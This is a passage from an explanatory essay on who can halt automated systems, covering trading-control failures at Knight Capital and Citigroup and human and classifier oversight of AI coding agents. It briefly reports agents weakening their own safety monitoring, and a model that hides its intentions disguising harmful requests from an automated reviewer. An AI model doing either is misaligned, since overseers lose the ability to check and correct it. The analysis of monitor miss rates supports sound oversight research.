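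Compliance staff have a weaker position. RTS 6 requires them to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with the people who know the technical details. They must also have either direct access to the kill function or contact at all times with somebody who has it. A firm can therefore meet the last requirement by giving its compliance officers that person's phone number. An officer without direct access has to persuade a colleague to stop the algorithm, which continues to send orders in the meantime.

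The standard also requires risk and compliance staff to have "sufficient authority to challenge" those who run the algorithms if the trading causes disorder or looks like market abuse. This authority is weaker than a veto, because the person challenged may have to answer, but RTS 6 does not require trading to stop in the meantime. Under RTS 6, senior management also designates who decides on new or substantially changed algorithms, and that person need not come from risk or compliance.

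National regulators in Europe have supervised these rules differently. After a flash crash hit Nordic share prices in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined how firms used pre-trade controls, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. This led to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), which gives regulators more detailed expectations about pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and addresses firms' growing use of AI in trading. Deloitte describes the briefing as non-binding but likely to have a large effect on supervision. According to *MiFID II*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, ESMA also encourages firms to check their own compliance against it.

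### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a routine software update. Knight was installing new code on its order router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

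The missed server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned this function on. When orders with that switch arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old function. It was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. But Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares in 2005 and hadn't tested the old function afterwards, so the server kept sending orders. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders.

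Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

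Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute for 45 minutes. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to cut the connection.

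The SEC's account contains no sign that anyone at Knight was afraid to stop the router, or that a manager forbade it. The firm was losing its own money, so its owners had good reason to want the router stopped quickly. Its staff had the authority to intervene in principle, but they did not understand what was happening and had no instructions to disconnect first and investigate later. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for human oversight, the staff mainly lacked epistemic access. Job protection or a more independent compliance officer would not have helped much, but an automatic limit on the account might have stopped the orders almost at once.

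### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Ten years later, Citigroup had automatic limits, but they did not cover a mistake that one of its traders made in London on the morning of 2 May 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

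One field on the screen multiplied the units by their price, which should have revealed the mistake. But a data feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks among them, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader was able to dismiss all at once without reading them, and did so. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm an order of about $196 billion.

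One of the 711 warnings, at the bottom of the list, concerned the size of the whole basket, which had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the software could not find the basket's value. Traders had also learned to expect these warnings. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader who had closed a relevant warning explained that it often appeared because of problems with market data.

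The hard blocks worked as designed and stopped more than half of the order by value. The FCA traced what happened to the rest.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

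Citigroup's mistaken sale was limited to $1.4 billion of shares because the algorithm was spreading it over the day and had only just begun. Several European indices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks let so much through because most of them applied to one share at a time. The limit was $2 billion for orders in any one share, while the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had also had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, and the mistaken basket was 111 times that size. The London desk had no such limit, and the FCA says one would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added one there eleven days after the incident, which suggests that cost or technical difficulty had not been a serious obstacle.

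Monitoring was no more effective than the warnings. The trading system issued 284 alerts about the size of the orders within six seconds of receiving them. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that usually looked after outside clients. That desk did not pass the alerts on. While prices fell, its staff were answering clients' questions and calling other desks to find out what had caused the drop.

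The trader who had entered the order was the only person who stopped it. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and cancelled the order three and a half minutes later, after several attempts. A separate risk team, whose software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

### Warnings, vetoes and fixed limits

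Citigroup's pop-up mixed warnings with hard blocks. A warning leaves the decision with the recipient, so it fails if that person is busy, used to false alarms or keen to finish the trade. A hard block does not depend on anyone's attention. The trader dismissed 711 messages, probably without reading most of them, but could not override the 65 that were hard blocks, even though they looked like the others.

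A veto differs from both because it needs a second person's judgement. Suppose a risk manager must approve any basket above $1 billion. The manager could check for mistakes, and a trader with a good reason for a huge order could explain it. But the manager might be on leave, approve too readily after a hundred harmless requests, or fear an argument with a trader who earns the bank a lot of money. If several risk managers could approve the order, the trader might look for the most lenient one.

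A limit that nobody on the trading desk can change avoids these problems as long as it stays unchanged. No employee has to risk a career by confronting the trader over a particular order. This makes fixed limits attractive wherever overseers are easy to replace and the danger can be expressed as a number. A fixed limit would be much harder to write for the cases that naviHealth's staff argued about, where the question was whether a particular patient was ready to go home.

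A fixed limit that is too low blocks legitimate trades, and traders will press for exceptions. If it is too high, it stops few mistaken orders. A trader who meant to sell $58 million could enter an order 60 times too large without reaching a $4 billion basket limit. Citigroup's other limits might catch such an order, since the bank also lowered its hard limit per share from $2 billion to $250 million after the incident.

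### Who can change the limit

A fixed limit is set in advance, so the power to stop a trade lies with whoever sets it. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when share prices began to swing violently at the start of the pandemic, the Electronic Execution desk raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was defensible at the time, because a 5% threshold would have kept interrupting ordinary trades. But nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, long after the reason for it had passed.

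On 2 May 2022 the looser threshold suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more and reduced the mistaken sales. The desk that had raised the threshold was also covering the monitoring that morning and had the power to let suspended shares trade again. Its main job was to execute clients' orders well, so it had good reason to dislike interruptions. Neither regulator suggests that the desk raised the threshold for its own convenience.

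Under RTS 6, an exception to a pre-trade limit for a single trade must be temporary. A permanent change to the limit affects every later trade, but the standard does not specify who inside the firm may make one. It is stricter about clients who trade through a firm's connection, since only the firm may set or modify the limits on those trades. A bank's own traders are in some ways more dangerous than its clients, because they work beside the people who maintain the controls and may outrank them.

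Citigroup required its Risk and Compliance Council to approve changes to the limits in a system that quoted prices for equity derivatives, but the software did not enforce this rule. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders made about 985 changes to the system's maximum trade size between January 2020 and February 2021 without asking the council. The traders did not know that they needed approval.

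The direct harm may have been small, because only 31 of the changes raised the maximum trade size and the system played no part in the mistake of May 2022. But for more than a year the committee was unable to stop these changes, despite its formal authority over every change, and this happened without anyone dismissing, pressuring or outvoting its members. Citigroup could have protected the committee's veto by giving it the only password that could change the limits.

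If a firm enforces such a rule, the pressure shifts from many small decisions to one large one. A risk manager who refuses to raise a limit may hold up a whole desk's profits for months, and everyone knows who refused. In terms of the deterrence threshold, each refusal could raise the risk of dismissal far more than blocking one order would. The limit then depends on whether the firm can easily replace the person who sets it. Requiring two people from different departments to agree to any increase would make replacing that person harder, though it would also slow down sensible changes in a crisis like March 2020.

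### JPMorgan's new risk model

A firm can also keep a limit the same and change how it measures the risk. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, did this in early 2012 in its Chief Investment Office, where a trader was nicknamed the "London Whale" for his enormous positions in credit derivatives. Credit derivatives are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank limited the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day.

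*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the record of a March 2013 hearing by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit in January 2012. The bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut the reported risk by about half and ended the breach without making the positions any safer.

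A hypothetical trading desk has a VaR limit of $100 million and a reported VaR of $120 million, so it must reduce its positions or get permission to keep them. A new model then puts the VaR of the same positions at $60 million. The desk is now within its limit, and if risk grows in proportion to the positions, it could make them two thirds larger before reaching the limit. A risk manager who strictly enforced the limit would have no grounds to object.

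This resembles the earlier example of a ministry that redefines a category so that a job-centre adviser's objections no longer apply. Banks often have good reasons to replace a risk model, though, since one that overstates risk will block sensible trades. The timing of JPMorgan's change is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose the model to escape the limit. Stronger evidence against the change came in May 2012, when the bank withdrew the model after finding errors in how staff had implemented it. The portfolio eventually lost more than $6 billion.

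It would have been safer to run the old model beside the new one for several months and apply the limit to the higher of the two figures. The office would have missed some profitable trades if the new model had been right. Someone with enough standing would also have had to insist on this procedure while the office was over its limit and wanted the new model quickly.

### Findings without the power to stop

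Compliance and audit staff review how the controls work as a whole, so they often see a weakness long before it causes a loss. They usually respond by writing a report. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors wrote that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in the order system that later accepted the $444 billion basket. They warned that erroneous orders might get through and disrupt the market. That October, the bank's compliance risk team made a similar finding about the management of its share-trading desks.

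A month later the auditors tested 31 controls at the desk that would make the mistake and judged only 61% of them effective. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also been criticising the bank's controls, and in August 2020 it had written to firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. The mistake came 21 months after the auditors' first warning.

These reviewers were apparently free to say what they thought, since their ratings were harsh and the regulator does not report that anyone was punished for them. Citigroup also fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff identified between 2018 and 2022. But the auditors could not halt the desk's trading while the other problems remained, so managers decided which problems to fix first. Citigroup did not add the missing basket limit even after repeated criticism from a regulator.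 It was later fined about £62 million, more than the trading loss.

Knight's internal reviews had been less independent. Its compliance department led an assessment before the Market Access Rule took effect and concluded that the firm complied. The SEC found that the reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. For later reviews, Knight's written procedures required a senior member of the relevant business unit to approve the control staff's work. This gave the unit under review a say in the conclusions, although the SEC does not claim that anyone used it to suppress criticism. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

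The longest delay was at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. According to the SEC (2025), employees had recognised weaknesses in some of these models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC charged Two Sigma with failing to deal with the weaknesses reasonably. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The settlement also covered a separate breach of the rule that protects whistleblowers.

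In September 2025 the SEC charged Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller, with secretly manipulating at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his own pay, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025). If the allegation is true, the changes began more than two and a half years after colleagues had recognised weaknesses that could let someone change a model improperly. The firm could have made such manipulation much harder, whether or not managers acted on the warnings, by letting modellers propose changes but giving only an independent team the technical ability to install them.

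## Who inside an AI company can stop a code change, an agent or a model release?

People can object at several stages of an AI model's development and use. Contractors rate a model's answers during training, users approve the commands it wants to run, engineers review the code it writes, and executives and directors decide whether to release it. Software now does much of the rating, approving and reviewing. Directors can still stop a release, but they can lose their seats, as most of OpenAI's board did in November 2023.

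### Raters and the models that replace them

Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare the chatbots' answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, then trained the first model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

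OpenAI selected these raters partly for agreeing with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, using a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. Screening keeps out careless people, but it can also keep out people who understand the guidelines and disagree with them. The raters who passed still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

A rater cannot block an answer, because her ranking is one of many that the reward model turns into scores. If s is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A is:

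1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If 73% of raters prefer A, s is about 1.0. If the company drops dissenting raters until 95% of those left prefer A, s rises to about 2.9. Training then pushes the chatbot harder towards answers like A, although nobody has learned anything new about whether A is better.

Model judges reduce raters' influence further. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model use written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. People still rated how helpful the answers were. The method spares workers from reading disturbing text, and outsiders can read the principles. It also moves decisions about harm from many raters to the few people who write the principles.

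Many raters have since lost their jobs. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off at least 500 data annotators, mostly generalists, and planned to hire more specialists. The same month Wired reported that the contractor GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that could do the rating itself.

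The cuts continued in 2026. In February, Meta ended a contract, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators out of work, according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT. In Dublin, 720 jobs were at risk at a contractor that moderates content and trains AI. None of these reports shows that a company dismissed raters for disagreeing with its guidelines. The specialists who remain may find it easier to disagree, since a company cannot quickly replace someone with a rare doctorate.

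### How often users say no to an agent

When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, the person using it becomes its overseer. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. The user could stop the action at once by refusing, and she rarely had to fear for her job if she did.

Even so, users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they look harder at some requests than at others.

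To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones, which blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

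| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Tester and classifier | 137 |
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Adding the testers' veto to the classifier's would have blocked 6 more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people working on a real system may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. Even so, the difference between 800 and 6 is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

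The testers also got worse as they went on. By Anthropic's figures, they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tiring person about more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose a filter sends the user so few prompts that she keeps blocking 17% of the dangerous commands she sees. Since 29% of 17% is about 5%, the filter would roughly match asking her about everything if it passed on 29% of the dangerous commands, and a mediocre filter could pass on more than that.

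Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the skills it requires, because people who seldom do the work themselves become less able to judge it. Approvals from tired overseers may also affect later models. If a company treats approval as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less attentive.

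They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Anthropic's experiment supports the fatigue part of their argument, but it cannot show a lasting loss of skill, because the testers might have recovered after a night's sleep.

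### Classifiers that approve in the user's place

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default approver in new Claude Code sessions for most individual and team subscribers. As Anthropic described it earlier, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, instructed to err toward blocking, and then reasons step by step about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

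Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar option. It normally works inside a sandbox with limited access to files and the internet, and asks for approval before reaching outside it. One setting sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

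Both companies have published error rates for their automated reviewers.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic's classifier, earlier version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's classifier, August 2026 | 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
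| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic attacks using hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The earlier Anthropic version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its 17% miss rate comes from the most realistic test, which had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not give permission to overwrite its history.

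Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many of these overseers gave up the job willingly. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and some Codex users had let every command that began with "python" run without approval. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions adds protection for such users, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may reduce protection for someone who had been checking every command carefully.

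### When a person still has to review code

Software teams have traditionally required a colleague to approve each pull request, a proposed change to the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) explains why Anthropic has moved away from this. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. In Anthropic's separate main codebase, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

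The Claude Code team now wants most changes to be merged with at most one person involved, who can be the author. A classifier estimates each change's risk and sets whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Other Claude agents look for bugs, vote on one another's findings and check security, and an unresolved finding blocks the change. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated tests, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

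From June to September, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. That is a good result, but the total number of mistakes may have risen even as the rate fell, as with Meta's moderation systems. The reversal rate also excludes problems that nobody noticed.

The blogger paddo's main criticism is that all the automated reviewers are Claude, so their votes are not independent. Paddo checked 51 cases in which another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug. The figures are rough because 12 of the 29 came from a single large change and some of the bugs were introduced between the two reviews. They still suggest that another company's model can catch errors that more copies of Claude would miss.

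A person who has to approve a risky change may also know less about the surrounding code than reviewers once did. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team believes nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code.

The best independent evidence comes from a software company that does not develop frontier models. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

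| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 changes made at the start, about 3,100 were made at the end. The number with no human review rose from about 110 to about 990, roughly nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

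The reviewers at this company kept their jobs and their right to reject a change, but they had less time to use it. The target may have added pressure to approve, because delaying a pull request also slowed a colleague's progress towards the target. The study relied on activity logs, which do not record what reviewers were thinking.

### Who controls the settings

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that comments on pull requests, and promised in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool would not approve them because "that's still a human call". By November the company was offering one that could approve them. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reported that Anthropic had launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents that includes Claude Approvals.

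Claude Approvals follows a policy file stored with the customer's code. The file can require approval from two people for billing code and one for test data, or it can let Claude approve changes. If the file requires no human approval, a bot's change can be merged without any person looking at it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*. If a company's existing rules on GitHub, which hosts the code, require one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement. Anthropic's own team does not let an agent's approval replace a person's, but its customers can.

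Whoever can change an automated check's settings controls the check. Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main version of the code can turn Claude Approvals on, and an owner of the customer's account can turn it off for the whole organisation. The tool applies the policy already in force, so a programmer cannot loosen the rules in the same change those rules are supposed to block. But she could loosen them in an earlier change if the policy did not require anyone else to approve that change.

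A company's administrators can disable Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands, or make it the default. People at companies that use OpenAI's reviewing agent can rewrite the policy it follows, unless their employer has set one. A programmer who wants a person to check an agent's work may therefore be unable to insist on it, and a manager who finds the classifier too strict can relax it without persuading or dismissing anyone.

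Agents may be able to change the settings too. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

### The removal of OpenAI's board

Until November 2023, OpenAI's directors had unusually strong formal authority over a leading AI company. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November, four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman.

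Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake because they expected to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

OpenAI announced late on 21 November that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Brockman did not get his back. D'Angelo was the only director to stay, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

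OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, but their decision lasted less than five days. Nearly all of the staff could bring the company down by leaving, which a single reviewer could not do, and they used this power against the board. OpenAI would have lost most of its employees if it had gone ahead without Altman, and replacing the board was much less damaging.

The episode is weaker evidence about stopping a dangerous model, because the board dismissed Altman rather than blocking a release. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause of the dismissal was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. In a podcast that May, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors lacked information they needed to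 oversee releases.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to stop a release. Altman sat on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The agreements kept the committee within the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and confirmed that the committee can require safety measures or halt a release even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

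Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot block a model release itself. The company announced in 2023 that the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would gain the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. To stop a release, the trustees would have to choose directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
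|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Can delay or halt it | None directly; elects directors |
| Who chooses the members | The Foundation's board, from among its directors | The existing trustees |
| Who could weaken it | The Foundation's board, within its agreements with the two states | A large enough supermajority of shareholders, who can change the trust's powers without its consent |

The committee's independence depends on the Foundation's other directors, who could replace Kolter. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of them also sat on the board of the company that sells the models, and so had a duty to its shareholders. Kolter had no such duty, since he could attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

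Trustees at Anthropic choose their own successors, so managers cannot appoint more lenient ones, but the trust acts slowly. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether to release a model, and they informed the board and the trust before releasing it. The trustees could object, but the executives did not need their consent. Similarly, most product teams at Meta no longer need a risk reviewer's consent.

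Neither body is publicly known to have used a veto. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders could not distinguish a committee that had never objected from one whose objections always prevailed. OpenAI did scrap a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026. The journalist Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that this looked like the right decision, but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

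### Should safety-minded staff resign?

Most employees of AI companies have no seat on such a body, but they can refuse to work there. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged them to consider it. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that having far more information and resources than the public is a good reason for insiders to stay. He has an interest in the outcome because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

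The usual counterargument is that less careful people will take their places, which is the selection process described earlier. How much this matters depends on how much more likely the careful employee is than her successor to stop a dangerous release. If she has a 5% chance of stopping it and her successor would have a 1% chance, her departure makes the release four percentage points more likely. If managers would ignore both of them, her departure makes almost no difference, and she could do more good elsewhere. The argument for staying is therefore strongest for people with real authority.

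Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, then quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in the race to build AI that can improve itself, according to AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who feared that the race could end badly but had resigned themselves to it and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, many careful people who stay are not restraining the company. But this is the impression of one man who had decided to leave, and colleagues who argue with managers in private may not have told him.

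Coxon's departure also drew public attention to AI risk, which he could hardly have done by staying. That attention surged after he left, according to the September 2026 newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. His estimate was personal, not a company reply, but it shows that someone can share much of Coxon's fear and still stay.

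David Robinson's case fits the counterargument better. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The author of a safety report may have no power to halt a release but influences what directors and the public learn about it. A more compliant successor could leave out an awkward test result without anyone outside noticing. Comparing reports from before and after Robinson left might show whether they have become less frank, although a change could also reflect different models or new legal advice.

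Resigning one at a time also puts little pressure on a company, because it can replace people as they leave. OpenAI's employees succeeded in 2023 because almost all of them threatened to leave at once, made a clear demand and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Safety staff could likewise announce together that they would resign unless the company delayed a release. But they would be a much smaller group, and investors, who backed the OpenAI employees, would probably oppose them.

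## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

The European Union, Colorado and California have written human review into their rules on automated decisions. Their laws differ on when a person has to be involved, how much power that person needs and what the employer has to prove. None guarantees that reviewers who use their power will keep their jobs.

### Three duties in EU law

The AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act each bring in a person at a different point.

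| EU law | When a person must be involved | What the article specifies about that person |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While a high-risk system is in use | Competence, training, authority and support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | When someone asks for it after certain fully automated decisions | Nothing |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | When a platform decides a user's complaint | Appropriate qualifications |

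None of these articles sets a minimum time for a decision or limits the employer's freedom to replace the person who makes it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that an overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, to choose suitable overseers, who are usually its own employees.

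The Act does not define authority. A bank's job descriptions could allow credit officers to overrule the score, and the bank could still dismiss the officers who do so most often. The bank must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it generally doesn't have to record why an officer agreed or disagreed with a score.

The Act requires two reviewers for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. An organisation that wanted a doubtful match approved would have to persuade both of them.

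These duties were due to apply from August 2026. After amendments this year, most global companies have until December 2027, according to the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026). McClune complains that nobody has explained how to meet the requirement or who the overseer should be. In many companies, she writes, the overseer is a senior employee who lost their job to pay for AI and came back as a contractor to supervise the software. Such a person may be very good at spotting mistakes, but the company can remove them again by letting the contract lapse.

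### Symbolic reviewers and the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Some of these decisions are allowed, for example where national law permits them, but the people affected then have safeguards that include human intervention. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) describes this intervention as a legal backup for when automation fails, and notes that it is unclear whether the reviewer's mere presence is enough.

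The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. If an employee signs each decision, the company can argue that the decision is not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply. European courts have rejected two versions of this argument.

The first involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority, even though the lender's staff had formal authority.

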